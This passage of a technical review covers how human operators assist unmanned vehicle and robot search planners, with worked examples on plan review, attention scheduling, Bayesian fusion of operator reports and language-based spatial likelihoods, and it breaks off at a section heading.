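An operator can leave the objective unchanged and review the plans the planner makes from it. This helps when the operator notices something the planner has missed, but every review takes time away from other work, such as identifying targets. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from OPS-USERS, the test bed with four unmanned vehicles that Clare and colleagues used to study adjustable objectives.

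### From a proposed plan to an approved one

Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe how plan review works in OPS-USERS:

1. The planner computes a new schedule. If it predicts a result 10% better than the current schedule's, a button on the operator's map turns green and flashes.
2. The operator presses the button to open a comparison screen. Three shapes represent the current schedule, the proposed schedule and a working copy that the operator can edit. Each shape fills with color according to how much area the vehicles would search and how many tasks of each priority they would carry out, so the fullest shape marks the best plan.
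3. To ask "what if", the operator drags an unassigned task into the working copy. The planner recalculates and the shape changes. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel for the task, or have room only for more urgent ones, the task pops back out.
4. The operator accepts the proposed schedule or the working copy, or cancels and keeps the current schedule.
5. The approved tasks go to the vehicles, which decide among themselves which vehicle does what.

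The operator can also right-click on a neglected part of the map to create a search task there, with a priority and a time window. The planner then has to fit the new task in with the others.

Cummings and colleagues describe this operator as on the loop. By Baum and Laux's test, the operator is in the loop for the task list, because a new list takes effect only if the operator approves it, and on the loop for almost everything else. If the operator walks away, the vehicles keep following the last approved list, choose their own search paths and swap tasks with one another.

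### Seeing past the planner's horizon

The vehicles search when they have time to spare between tasks. They keep a map that gives each cell $i$ a probability $p_i$ of containing at least one undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction $f_i$ of a cell, the probability falls:

$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,\big(1 - f_i(t)\big)$$

The probability that a cell contains a target drops to zero once a vehicle has seen the whole cell, then rises again because targets may move in from neighboring cells. Each vehicle compares its possible paths and takes the one whose cells have the highest total probability. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, and the vehicles replan every second, so the experimenters limited each path to four waypoints.

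Suppose a drone can move in four directions at each step. The cells around it each have a probability of 0.02, and an unsearched valley that begins six steps away has 0.3 in each cell. Any four-step path over new cells totals 0.08, so a planner that looks only four steps ahead scores paths toward the valley no higher than the others. A ten-step path into the valley would total 1.6, against 0.2 for ten steps nearby, but finding it would mean comparing about a million paths instead of 256.

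An operator who creates a search task in the valley makes that comparison unnecessary. The drone then only needs the fastest route there, and the planner can handle the local search once the drone arrives. The operator needs to be good at noticing a promising area that the drone is ignoring, but not at planning paths.

A faster computer would plan further ahead, but the operator's knowledge would still matter because the model would still be missing some facts. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) calls automated schedulers "brittle" because they can consider only the variables and constraints that their designers identified as critical.

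### The 31-person replanning experiment

Two papers report an experiment on how useful this kind of help is. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how the rate of replanning affected operators. In the later paper, Cummings, How and colleagues examined whether operators improved on the planner's performance alone.

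Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then flew three ten-minute missions. A flashing button and a sound prompted them to review a new plan every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 seconds in another and every 120 seconds in the third. The planner could usually produce a better plan every ten seconds, but the experimenters withheld the extra plans to keep the intervals fixed.

Only nine of the 31 operators followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine with a "perfectly obedient" operator, one person who flew 27 missions, accepted every proposed plan and never created a search task. The nine changed about 30% of the plans.

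| Measure | The nine operators, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable improvement; the planner kept track 79% to 99% of the time |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

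People added nothing to tracking, as might be expected, since it depends on fast calculations about where several targets and vehicles will be. Once the operator had identified a hostile target, destroying it followed fixed rules, and a person had to approve the launch in either case.

Part of the human advantage in area covered at 30 and 45 seconds may come from a flaw in the planning schedule that longer intervals would fix without any human judgment. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the prompts became less frequent, until they matched the other group's. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next review, which left the vehicles more time to search.

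At 120 seconds the nine operators searched about as much area as the obedient operator but found over 20% more targets, so they must have sent the vehicles to better places or sent them back at better times.

### What nine operators out of 31 can show

After the experiment, Cummings and colleagues picked out the nine participants by their behavior. These nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. They also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. The comparison therefore shows what a willing and capable operator can add to this planner, a narrower finding than the paper's general claim that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%.

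The published comparison leaves out the other 22, whose results could greatly change the conclusion. If each of the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 matched it, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15%. If the 22 found 20% fewer targets than the obedient operator, there would be almost no average gain.

It is also unclear whether following the prompts made people perform better, because people who were already good at the task may have found it easier to keep up. Willingness to follow prompts isn't always a sign of good judgment, since Clare's thesis found that frequent gamers were more likely to over-trust the planner.

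Having one person play the obedient operator matters less, because the role involved almost no decisions and using the same person kept reaction times consistent. A bigger problem is that the obedient operator, unlike the nine, neither edited plans nor created search tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two activities. Given the four-waypoint horizon, search tasks alone might account for most of the extra targets, in which case plan review added little. A simple program that created search tasks in long-neglected areas might also have closed some of the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

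### How often an operator can review a plan

Human-factors researchers often measure workload by utilization, the percentage of a mission during which the operator is busy. In OPS-USERS, an operator counts as busy while creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving launches, answering chat messages or reviewing plans, but not while watching the map. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance could drop significantly once utilization passed 70%.

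Frequent prompts can easily push an operator over that threshold. Suppose each review takes 15 seconds and other tasks keep the operator busy 25% of the time. Utilization would be about 38% with a prompt every 120 seconds, 58% with one every 45 seconds and 75% with one every 30 seconds.

The nine selected operators averaged only 44%, with no significant difference between the three intervals. The analysis by Cummings, Clare and Hart, which also covered people who resisted the prompts, found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and eventually poorer performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and chose to replan rapidly added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. The 44% average therefore describes the people who coped best. It may also understate how occupied they were, since an operator who spends the remaining 56% of a mission studying the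 map has little attention to spare.

Utilization differs from how busy people feel, so the lower workload ratings that Ji and colleagues' drone operators gave do not show how close the operators were to the 70% threshold.

One possible remedy is to let operators choose how often they are prompted. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or turned the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

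The participants changed the setting in 54 of the 87 missions. They were most likely to change it when it started at 120 seconds, apparently because they did not want to wait that long. Still, the starting value strongly influenced the interval they used. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds when the setting started at 30, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and 93 seconds when it started at 120.

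Workload differed between intervals when they were fixed, but not between starting intervals when operators could adjust them. Missions with a 30-second starting interval had the fewest targets found and the least tracking time, even though operators opened the comparison screen about equally often whatever the starting value. The prompts may have reduced performance by interrupting other work, although the experiment did not test this directly. Clare, Maere and Cummings found no overall improvement in performance from the dial. A designer who adds one still has to choose a sensible starting value, because many operators will not change it.

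### Scheduling the operator's attention

If an operator's time is scarce, a planner can allocate it much as it allocates sensor time. In *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, Srivastava, Surana and Bullo model a camera drone that moves between regions and sends back images. The images wait in a queue, and the operator decides whether each one shows an anomaly. Software recommends how long to spend on each image, when to rest and where the drone should go next.

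The model assumes that the operator's chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(at - b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on the image, and $a$ and $b$ describe how hard it is. The chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The software chooses the times that maximize the expected number of correct decisions, giving more weight to more important images.

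Suppose three equally important images arrive, the operator has 15 seconds in total, and $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ for each image. A skipped image counts as zero.

| Seconds on each image | Chance of a correct decision on each | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 7.5, 7.5, 0 | 0.92, 0.92, 0 | 1.85 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The best choice is to skip one image. Dividing the time equally leaves the operator guessing on all three, while spending it all on one adds certainty of little value. If one image were three times as important as the others, it would get about 8.2 seconds, one of the others would get 6.8, and the third would still get none.

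The model also tracks how heavily the operator has been working, using a utilization ratio $x$ that moves toward 1 during work and toward 0 during rest. After $t$ seconds of work and $r$ seconds of rest, a ratio that began at $x_0$ becomes:

$$x = \left(1 - e^{-t/\delta} + x_0 e^{-t/\delta}\right) e^{-r/\delta}$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how quickly the ratio changes. If $\delta$ is 60 seconds, an operator who starts at 0.7 reaches 0.9 after 66 seconds of continuous work and needs 15 seconds of rest to return to 0.7. Srivastava and colleagues keep the ratio between 0.5 and 0.9 in their example, because they assume people slow down when they have too little to do as well as too much. An operator at 0.9 takes about twice as long on the same image as one at 0.5.

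In a real mission, images keep arriving and lose value as they wait. The software handles this with a receding horizon. It plans for the next ten images, applies the plan only to the first, then replans with the updated queue. In simulations, the benefit per image stayed almost constant until new images arrived as fast as the operator could finish the old ones, and then it fell. Srivastava and colleagues recommend designing the system for that arrival rate.

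The operator's decisions then guide the drone. The software keeps a running score $\Lambda_k$ for each region $k$ and updates it after each decision $d$ about an image from that region:

$$\Lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \Lambda_k + \ln \frac{P(d \mid \text{anomaly})}{P(d \mid \text{no anomaly})}\right)$$

The system declares an anomaly when a region's score passes a threshold, and until then it sends the drone more often to regions with high scores. The time allotted to each image affects how much the operator's decision changes the score. Suppose an unhurried operator reports an anomaly in 90% of the images that contain one and 10% of those that don't. Each positive report adds 2.2 to the score, so three in a row would pass a threshold of 5. For a hurried operator with rates of 60% and 40%, each positive report adds only 0.41, so passing the threshold would take 13 in a row. Cutting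 the time per image can therefore mean many more flights to the same region.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with assumed curves for the operator. They note that real operators vary widely and that the method still needs to be tested with people.

### A search schedule built on operator data

Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings, in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, started from data instead. They used results from earlier simulated drone missions to estimate how often operators found the target in an image, given how long they searched:

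$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.3 + 0.037t}}$$

This probability falls as the search gets longer. In their example, five images are available, each with a reward for finding its target, and the operator has 250 time units.

| Image | Reward | Average search time | Chance of finding the target | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 52 | 59% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 64 | 48% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 78 | 36% | 2.5 |
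| 4 | 3.1 | 96 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 118 | 11% | 0.8 |

A scheduler that assumes the operator always succeeds picks images 3 and 5, for a predicted reward of 14.3. The expected reward of that choice is only about 3.3, because the operator will probably miss the target in image 5. A scheduler that includes the operator's error rate picks images 1, 2 and 3, with an expected reward of about 5.2.

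In their model, Srivastava and colleagues assume that a longer look makes a correct decision more likely, whereas accuracy falls with time in the curve that Bertuccelli and colleagues fitted. Bertuccelli and colleagues note that operators can become less accurate over time, for instance through boredom. Another likely reason is that hard images take longer and also produce more misses. Both curves could then be right, because more time may help on any given image even though the images that take the longest have the worst results. A scheduler can use the falling curve to decide which images to avoid, but the curve does not imply that operators should hurry.

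The schedules are also sensitive to errors in the model. When Bertuccelli and colleagues varied the curve within its statistical uncertainty, the best set of images changed for longer missions. In one simulation, replacing average search times with realistic, variable ones reduced the reward by almost 10%. That is a large loss compared with the gain from scheduling. Their scheduler beat a simple rule, which always took the most rewarding image that would fit in the remaining time, by about 5% in one set of simulations and 20% in another. The rule stood in for a human operator, so the gain over real operators could be larger or smaller.

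### Telling operators where to look

A good schedule for attention helps only if people work well under it. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tested this with a simulated search of a building. The operator had eight minutes to send robots to collect 22 objects and get the robots out again. For each object, the operator also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

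In the first study, 16 people each managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. They collected the most objects with about six robots, but they kept losing more robots as the teams grew. Operators with eight robots could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two idle, but only three people did this. Most sent in too many robots and then spent the last minute rushing them out without any objects.

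Crandall and colleagues used the data to build a model of the operator and the robots, and searched for the best order for attending to robots in each minute of the mission. The model predicted that operators with eight robots who followed this order would collect more than one additional object per mission and lose fewer than half as many robots.

In the second study, 12 people managed eight robots in three modes. They chose robots freely in the first and saw the model's recommendations highlighted in the second. In the third, they had to take whichever robot the software selected, although they could switch off selections they disagreed with. Scores did not differ significantly between modes (p = 0.609), and the average was lowest when the software chose. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it showed no sign of the large benefit the model had predicted.

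The prediction failed because the model used the same working speed whether the person or the software chose the robot. People took about 1.6 seconds longer per robot when the software chose, partly because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not picked. Once Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the model, its predictions fit the results. The researchers had already corrected the model for a computer upgrade that made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15.

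People followed the highlighted recommendations only about 60% of the time, and their choices matched the recommendations 50% of the time when they could not see them. Eight of the 12 preferred this mode, and several said it drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Eight liked the automatic mode least, although it lowered their perceived workload. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. The operators' scores do not show that guidance works better, so the reasons to favor it are that operators preferred it and can ignore the model when it is wrong.

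### Deciding when to look again

Software can also plan around an operator's errors without managing the operator's attention. *Optimal Human-Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (Kalyanam, Pachter and colleagues, 2016) describes a controller for a camera drone that flies over a series of known objects. The operator classifies each object as a target or not, and the controller decides whether the drone should return for a second look, and from what altitude and angle. The drone has a fixed number of revisits, so using one on an early object may leave none for a more doubtful object later.

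The controller relies on confusion matrices, tables of how often the operator gives each answer when the object is a target and when it is not. Kalyanam and colleagues measured these for different viewing conditions, because the same operator makes more mistakes when the view is poor.

Such a table can help decide which object to revisit. Suppose half the objects are targets and that, on a poor first view, the operator recognizes 80% of the targets but also calls 35% of the other objects targets. An object that the operator calls a target has a 70% chance of being one, and an object that the operator rejects still has a 24% chance. If a second look from a better position is right 95% of the time, whether or not the object is a target, its expected information gain is 0.62 bits for the first object and 0.54 bits for the second. With one revisit left, the drone should return to the object that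 the operator called a target. If the operator mostly erred by missing targets instead, the rejected object could be the better choice.

With the controller, the operator's false alarm rate was 5% and the missed detection rate was 12%, both significantly lower than without it. Any second look under better conditions would produce some of that improvement. Measuring the value of the controller's choices would require a comparison in which the operator gets the same number of revisits, but they are chosen by the operator or at random. The figures come from one operator, though Kalyanam and colleagues suggest that other people could see similar improvements.

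This arrangement reverses the roles in OPS-USERS, where people added most by deciding where the vehicles should search. The difference is probably due to the task. The inspection drone has a list of known objects and a fixed number of revisits, so software can work through the consequences of each choice. The OPS-USERS vehicles were looking for an unknown number of moving targets and could plan only four waypoints ahead.

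## Using what the operator sees and knows as sensor data

Kalyanam and colleagues' drone controller treats the operator's classifications as readings from a sensor with known error rates. The same method can handle information that an operator volunteers, such as a sighting on a security camera or a remark that the target is north of the farm. For each place the target could be, the system needs the likelihood of the statement, which is the probability that the operator would make it if the target were there. The system can then update its belief about the target's location by Bayes' rule, as it would after a radar or camera reading.

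### Turning a statement into a likelihood

Suppose the operator reports that the target is in cell 3 or 4 before the sensor in the four-cell search has looked anywhere. The operator is right 80% of the time, so the probability of this report is 0.8 if the target is in one of those cells and 0.2 if it is not.

| Cell | Belief before | Likelihood of the report | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
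| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The products add to 0.38, and dividing each one by that sum gives the new belief. The sensor now looks at cell 3 first instead of cell 1. The probability that the target is in cell 3 or 4 rises from 0.30 to only 0.63, because the earlier belief favored the other two cells. Entropy rises from 1.85 to 1.89 bits because the report conflicts with that belief.

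The size of the change depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. A report from someone who is right half the time would change nothing. A report from someone who is right only 30% of the time is useful if the system uses the correct figure. The same report would then lower the probability of cells 3 and 4 from 0.30 to 0.16.

A phrase like "north of the farm" has no sharp boundary. A common way to model it is the softmax function, which gives the probability of each statement $l$ that the operator might make when the target is at position $x$:

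$$P(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_l \cdot x + b_l}}{\sum_c e^{w_c \cdot x + b_c}}$$

The sum covers all the available statements, such as "north", "south" and "near". The weights $w$ and offsets $b$ determine where the most likely description changes and how sharply. For example, on a north-south line through the farm, with $x$ in hundreds of meters north of its center, the exponents might be $4(x-1)$ for "north", 0 for "near" and $4(-x-1)$ for "south". The probability that the operator says "north" is then 0.12 for a target 50 meters north of the center, 0.50 at 100 meters and 0.88 at 150 meters. The report shifts the belief northward without ruling out a target at the edge of the farm. "Not north" has the complementary likelihoods, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, so the system can also learn from negative statements.

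### HARPS: sketches, statements and answers

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, built a search system around such statements. HARPS stands for Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing. A drone with only a rough map looks for a target that may be driving on roads or moving on foot. A remote operator watches security cameras and the drone's own video, and communicates with the drone as follows:

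1. The operator outlines an area on the map and labels it, for example "Pond".
2. The software simplifies the outline. In one example, it reduced a roughly rectangular drawing of 661 points to a shape with 21 corners, and then to one with four.
3. It builds a softmax model from the corners, with one region for "near" and others for north, south, east and west. It can also add an "inside" region.
4. The label joins the system's vocabulary. The operator can now volunteer that the target is, or is not, north of the pond, and the drone can ask whether it is.
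5. The planner computes a new plan using the current belief and the longer list of possible questions.

The vocabulary is empty at the start of a mission, so every landmark in it comes from the operator. Operators can also report how the target is traveling. If they confirm that the target is still on the road, the drone can predict faster movement along fewer routes.

HARPS models the search as a POMDP, but each sketch changes the available questions and the observation model, so a policy computed before the mission would soon be out of date. The planner instead simulates many possible futures from the current belief and chooses the action that does best on average. It does this while the drone carries out its previous action, dividing the planning time among the possible next sensor reports according to their probability. In simulation, this raised the capture rate to 85%, from 76% for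 a planner that did not anticipate the next report.

Two numbers describe the operator. Accuracy is the probability that a statement is right, and availability is the probability that the operator answers a question. HARPS treats all wrong statements as equally likely, so an operator who should say "east" is as likely to say "west" as "northeast". Burks and colleagues acknowledge that other models may be more realistic. The planner also applies a small penalty for each question, which the next section discusses.

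### What HARPS achieved

The simulated tests took place in an area one kilometer square. The drone had ten minutes to catch the target, which meant getting within 75 meters of it with the target in view. On roads, the target was faster than the drone. The drone caught it in 63% of runs by itself and in 82% with a simulated operator whose accuracy and availability were both 90%. Each figure comes from 250 runs.

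Thirty-six people then each helped the drone in three simulated searches of up to 15 minutes each. In one search they could only answer the drone's questions, in another they could only volunteer information, and in a third they could do both. Burks and colleagues also ran the drone 40 times without human help.

| | Answering only | Volunteering only | Both | Drone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 77.8% | 88.9% | 97.2% | 47.5% (45.5% in the paper's table) |
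| Average time to capture | 303 s | 313 s | 305 s | 338 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 7 | 3.2 (3.4 in the table) | 3.3 | 3.4 (3.2 in the table) | not applicable |
| Trust, from 0 to 7 | 3.6 | 3.47 (3.6 in the table) | 4.0 | not applicable |

The paper's text and table disagree in four places. The capture rate for the drone alone must be 47.5%, or 19 captures in 40 runs, because no whole number of captures gives 45.5%. The workload scores for answering and for both forms of communication appear to be swapped, but the differences were not statistically significant in either version. Trust, which a later section covers, was higher with both forms than with volunteering alone, but this difference also narrowly missed significance.

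All three kinds of help clearly improved on the drone alone, but their ranking is less certain. People made 35 captures when they could both volunteer information and answer questions, 32 when they could only volunteer information, and 28 when they could only answer questions. The three-capture gap between the first two conditions would occur by chance about 36% of the time, and the seven-capture gap between the first and last only about 3% of the time. These calculations ignore that the same people took part in every condition, but they suggest that adding volunteered information to questions made a real difference. Whether adding questions to volunteered information helped remains uncertain.

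The average times don't show most of the benefit because they leave out failed searches. The simulated and human results are also hard to compare directly because the simulations used random starting positions and the human study used three fixed ones. The drone alone did worse in the human study despite having five more minutes, which suggests that the fixed positions were harder.

### Differences between operators

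People whose statements were more accurate tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation in average capture times. Availability, the share of the drone's questions a person answered, had no clear effect. One person who answered 31% of the questions caught the target in 188 seconds, while another who answered 80% took 168 seconds. Participants answered 57% on average, far below the 90% in the main simulation, and some said the questions were hard to notice.

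The simulations suggested an ideal rate of about one new sketch per minute. Fewer sketches left the drone with too small a vocabulary, and more gave it too many possible questions to consider. The human study did not confirm this rate. Participants drew between one and 14 sketches per search, and the drone made captures in under two minutes with as few as one sketch and as many as nine. Large numbers did seem risky, as the searches with 14, 13 and 11 sketches all failed, with the drone repeating routes.

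One participant deliberately gave a false report, which the system's model of human error does not cover. The drone kept drifting toward a town with many roads, so the participant reported that the target was somewhere else. The drone left the town, and a later, accurate report helped it make the capture. Burks and colleagues point out that saying the target was not in the town would have worked equally well. That statement would also have avoided adding false evidence for another location.

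Some other participants also tried to direct the drone to particular places, and Burks and colleagues found that poor performers often did this. The drone could frustrate them by flying somewhere other than the location they reported, sometimes to cut off an escape route. Operators who can only submit observations have a reason to disguise orders as observations, so a system may need to give them a separate way to change the plan or the objective.

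### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

HARPS treats the operator's accuracy as known in advance and constant. A wrong value can distort the belief badly. If the system in the four-cell search assumed an accuracy of 95%, the operator's report would raise the combined probability of cells 3 and 4 to 0.89. If the operator's true accuracy were 60%, the correct figure would be 0.39.

Burks and colleagues simulated 25 combinations of the operator's true and assumed accuracy, with values from 30% to 95%. Captures depended mainly on the true accuracy. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect, except that underestimating the operator helped slightly. The drone never did significantly worse than it did alone. But each combination had only 50 runs, so a capture rate near 63% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

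An alternative is to judge each report separately. Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, consider a scientist who helps a planetary robot find particular rocks and may mistake an uninteresting rock for an interesting one. Their method calculates the probability that a report is correct from a general error rate and how well the report fits the current belief. When there are several targets, it also calculates which one the scientist probably means.

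Suppose that 20% of the operator's reports in the four-cell search are mistaken, and that a mistaken operator names cells 3 and 4 half the time, wherever the target is. The original belief gives those cells a probability of 0.30, so a report naming them has a 71% chance of being correct (0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5)). If the belief had given them 0.10, the chance would be 44%. A method that assumes a fixed error rate would use 80% in both cases.

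In simulated searches, Wakayama and Ahmed found that the method coped with a wide range of errors and ambiguous references. But it gives the least weight to some of the most valuable reports, because an operator who has seen something the sensors missed will often contradict the belief.

### Learning how reliable a person is

Muesing's 2019 University of Colorado thesis, *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, estimates the operator's reliability during the mission. The task is to identify the types of objects that a surveillance system is tracking. Software makes a first assessment from noisy signals and can then pass an object to the operator, who says that it is or is not a particular type. The model is hierarchical because it has one level of uncertainty about the object and another about the operator.

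The system learns how accurate the operator is by counting correct and wrong reports. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of eight correct reports and two wrong ones, which gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. After the operator reports that the target is in cell 3 or 4, the system calculates a 63% chance that the report is correct. On average, it therefore adds 0.63 to the correct count and 0.37 to the wrong one, and the estimate falls to 78%. If the sensor then finds the target in cell 3, the estimate rises to nine out of 11, or 82%, and if it finds the target in cell 1, the estimate falls to eight out of 11, or 73%.

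Muesing's program keeps separate counts for different kinds of correct and wrong reports. This makes an exact calculation impractical, so the program approximates the answer by Gibbs sampling. It randomly draws a type for the object using the current error rates, draws new error rates using that type, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The operator error rates estimated from one object become the starting point for the next. A simpler version assumes that the operator makes the same kinds of mistakes with every type. It needs 16 error rates instead of 500 and identified objects equally well.

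Muesing tested the method on four simulated operators, each with 30 runs of 100 objects. The software alone was right about 80% of the time.

| Simulated operator | Correct reports | Correct identifications with the operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 92.2% | 90% |
| Second | 80.2% | up to 83% |
| Third | 75.8% | about 80% |
| Novice | 71.6% | lower at first, then rising toward 80% |

The second operator was no more accurate than the software but still helped a little, which is possible when the two make different mistakes. The novice made the results somewhat worse at the start because the system initially overestimated the novice's accuracy. The system then learned to send the novice very few objects, and the results approached those of the software alone.

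The system learned how reliable the operators were without being told the true types. It judged their reports partly by its own first assessment, so an operator who correctly disagreed with that assessment could look unreliable until enough other evidence arrived. The simulated operators also had fixed error rates, while real operators' rates may drift with fatigue or practice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

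A system can use Bayes' rule to multiply the likelihoods of several reports only if the reports are independent given the target's position, but people often repeat themselves. Suppose the operator of the four-cell search says "cell 3 or 4" again without having seen anything new. If the system treats this as a second independent report, the belief becomes 0.07, 0.05, 0.58 and 0.29. The combined probability of cells 3 and 4 rises from 0.63 to 0.87, and entropy drops from 1.89 to 1.48 bits.

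Muesing's model deals with repetition by letting each report $O_{k+1}$ depend on the previous one as well as on the true type $X$:

$$P(O_1, \ldots, O_N \mid X) = P(O_1 \mid X) \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} P(O_{k+1} \mid O_k, X)$$

Suppose the operator repeats 95% of correct reports and 85% of incorrect ones. A repetition then raises the probability of cells 3 and 4 only from 0.63 to 0.66. If the operator repeated every report, a repetition would not change the probability.

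In Muesing's tests with five types of object, a version that treated all reports as independent did worse than the software alone, even with the expert's help. It became most confident in conclusions that were often wrong. With ten types, the software alone was right 69% of the time. The independent version improved on that, but less than the full model, which reached 85%. The simulated operators repeated themselves exactly as the full model assumed, which favored that model. The tests show how much repetition can hurt a system that ignores it, but not how often real operators repeat themselves.

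An operator can also repeat evidence that came from the sensor. Suppose a positive report has raised the belief that the target is in cell 1 to 0.857. The operator sees the bright cell on the belief map and says that the target is probably there. If the system treats this as an independent report with 80% accuracy, the belief rises to 0.96, although the only evidence is still one sensor reading that could have been a false alarm.

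HARPS can make this error because its operator can see both the system's belief and the drone's video, while its update assumes that human and robot observations are independent. Muesing's model links each report to the operator's previous report but not to the software's assessment, which the operator can also see. Muesing says the improvements depend on the operator having information that the software lacks. One safeguard would be to record the source of each report, so that the system could distinguish a sighting on another camera from a comment based on the system's own map.

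### Understanding ordinary sentences

Newer systems let operators use their own words. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the target, the landmark and the relation between them from a typed sentence. A neural network then uses the map to produce the likelihood. For a building with several entrances, for example, the likelihood for "in front of" has a separate area of high probability at each entrance.

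A network learned from the judgments of 56 people about whether phrases such as "next to" fitted marked locations on maps. It predicted such judgments about as well as rules written by experts. Unlike the rules, it also captured people's tendency to judge "near" by a small building's overall outline, ignoring any recesses.

Sitdhipol and colleagues tested the system in 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. The language model interpreted 97.7% of the sentences correctly, even though about a third contained a typing error. The robot needed 1,054 steps on average when it used both human reports and its own camera, compared with 2,021 using only the camera and 1,804 using only the reports. The conditions suited this kind of fusion, because the bag never moved and the person had accurate information that the robot lacked. Whenever a security camera had the bag in view, the interface showed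 the person its exact position.

A language model can interpret a sentence correctly and still be far too confident about what it implies. In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study statements such as "I left my backpack on the table", which don't specify which table or where on it the backpack is. In their system, a language model lists the possible tables with a probability for each. A second model, trained on indoor scenes, predicts a spread of positions for each table. The robot combines the result with its camera data.

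They compared this with three ways of getting the whole prediction from general-purpose models. In one of these, the squared errors were 24 times as large as the model's stated uncertainty implied, and 57 times as large in unfamiliar buildings. The next table shows how much probability the robot's belief gave to the object's true location in simulation. The figures are averages over each run. Zero matches a uniform guess, and each additional bit doubles the probability.

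| Source of the language likelihood | Camera saw the object (44 runs) | Camera never saw it (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.9 bits | −7.5 bits |
| Trained model | +5.4 bits | +2.4 bits |
| General-purpose models | −2.7 to −9.0 bits | −1.7 to −7.1 bits |

When the camera saw the object, ignoring language would have worked better than using any of the general-purpose models. These models placed nearly all the probability in the wrong area, and later images could not correct the error. Naveen and colleagues conclude that overconfident language is worse than none, but their other ten runs, though too few to settle the question, do not support this. In those runs, every general-purpose model did at least slightly better than the camera alone, perhaps because even a poor hint helps when the camera has found nothing.

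An operator may know what the target looks like without knowing where it is. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) describes a robot that searches for an object from a description such as "red barrel with a circular blue lid". The description helps the robot judge whether an object it has found is the right one and whether it is worth moving to see the object from another side, but it doesn't indicate which area to search first.

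There is still little evidence from outside simulation. Naveen and colleagues ran their system on a real four-legged robot in three places, and the trained model again gave the true location more probability than a uniform guess would. Their method assumes that language and vision are independent, and it works only if the landmark is already on the robot's map. It gives no probability to unmapped areas, so someone who left the backpack in a new room could not direct the robot there. Naveen and colleagues suggest that future versions could detect when a person's statement persistently conflicts with what the camera shows, and then ask the person what they meant.

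## When the system should ask a person, and what it should ask

A robot that asks its operator to clarify a remark interrupts whatever the operator is doing. Each query takes time and attention, and sometimes scarce bandwidth. To decide whether to ask, the system has to estimate how much the answer would help and weigh that against these demands.

### How much an answer tells the system

A planner can score a query with the same formula as a sensor reading, using the operator's error rate in place of the sensor's. In the four-cell search, the belief before the first look is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With an operator who is right 80% of the time, the question "Is it in cell 1 or 4?" is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no", so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The operator's errors account for 0.72 bits of this, which leaves an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. "Is it in cell 3 or 4?"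 has an expected gain of only 0.24 bits, because "no" is the more likely answer.

A busy operator may not answer. If the operator answers 60% of questions, and silence does not depend on where the target is, the gain from the first question falls to 0.17 bits. A look at cell 1 gains 0.51 bits, so the question is a poor substitute for a look. Asking makes more sense when the operator can answer while the sensor is still moving into position.

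### How much an answer changes the decision

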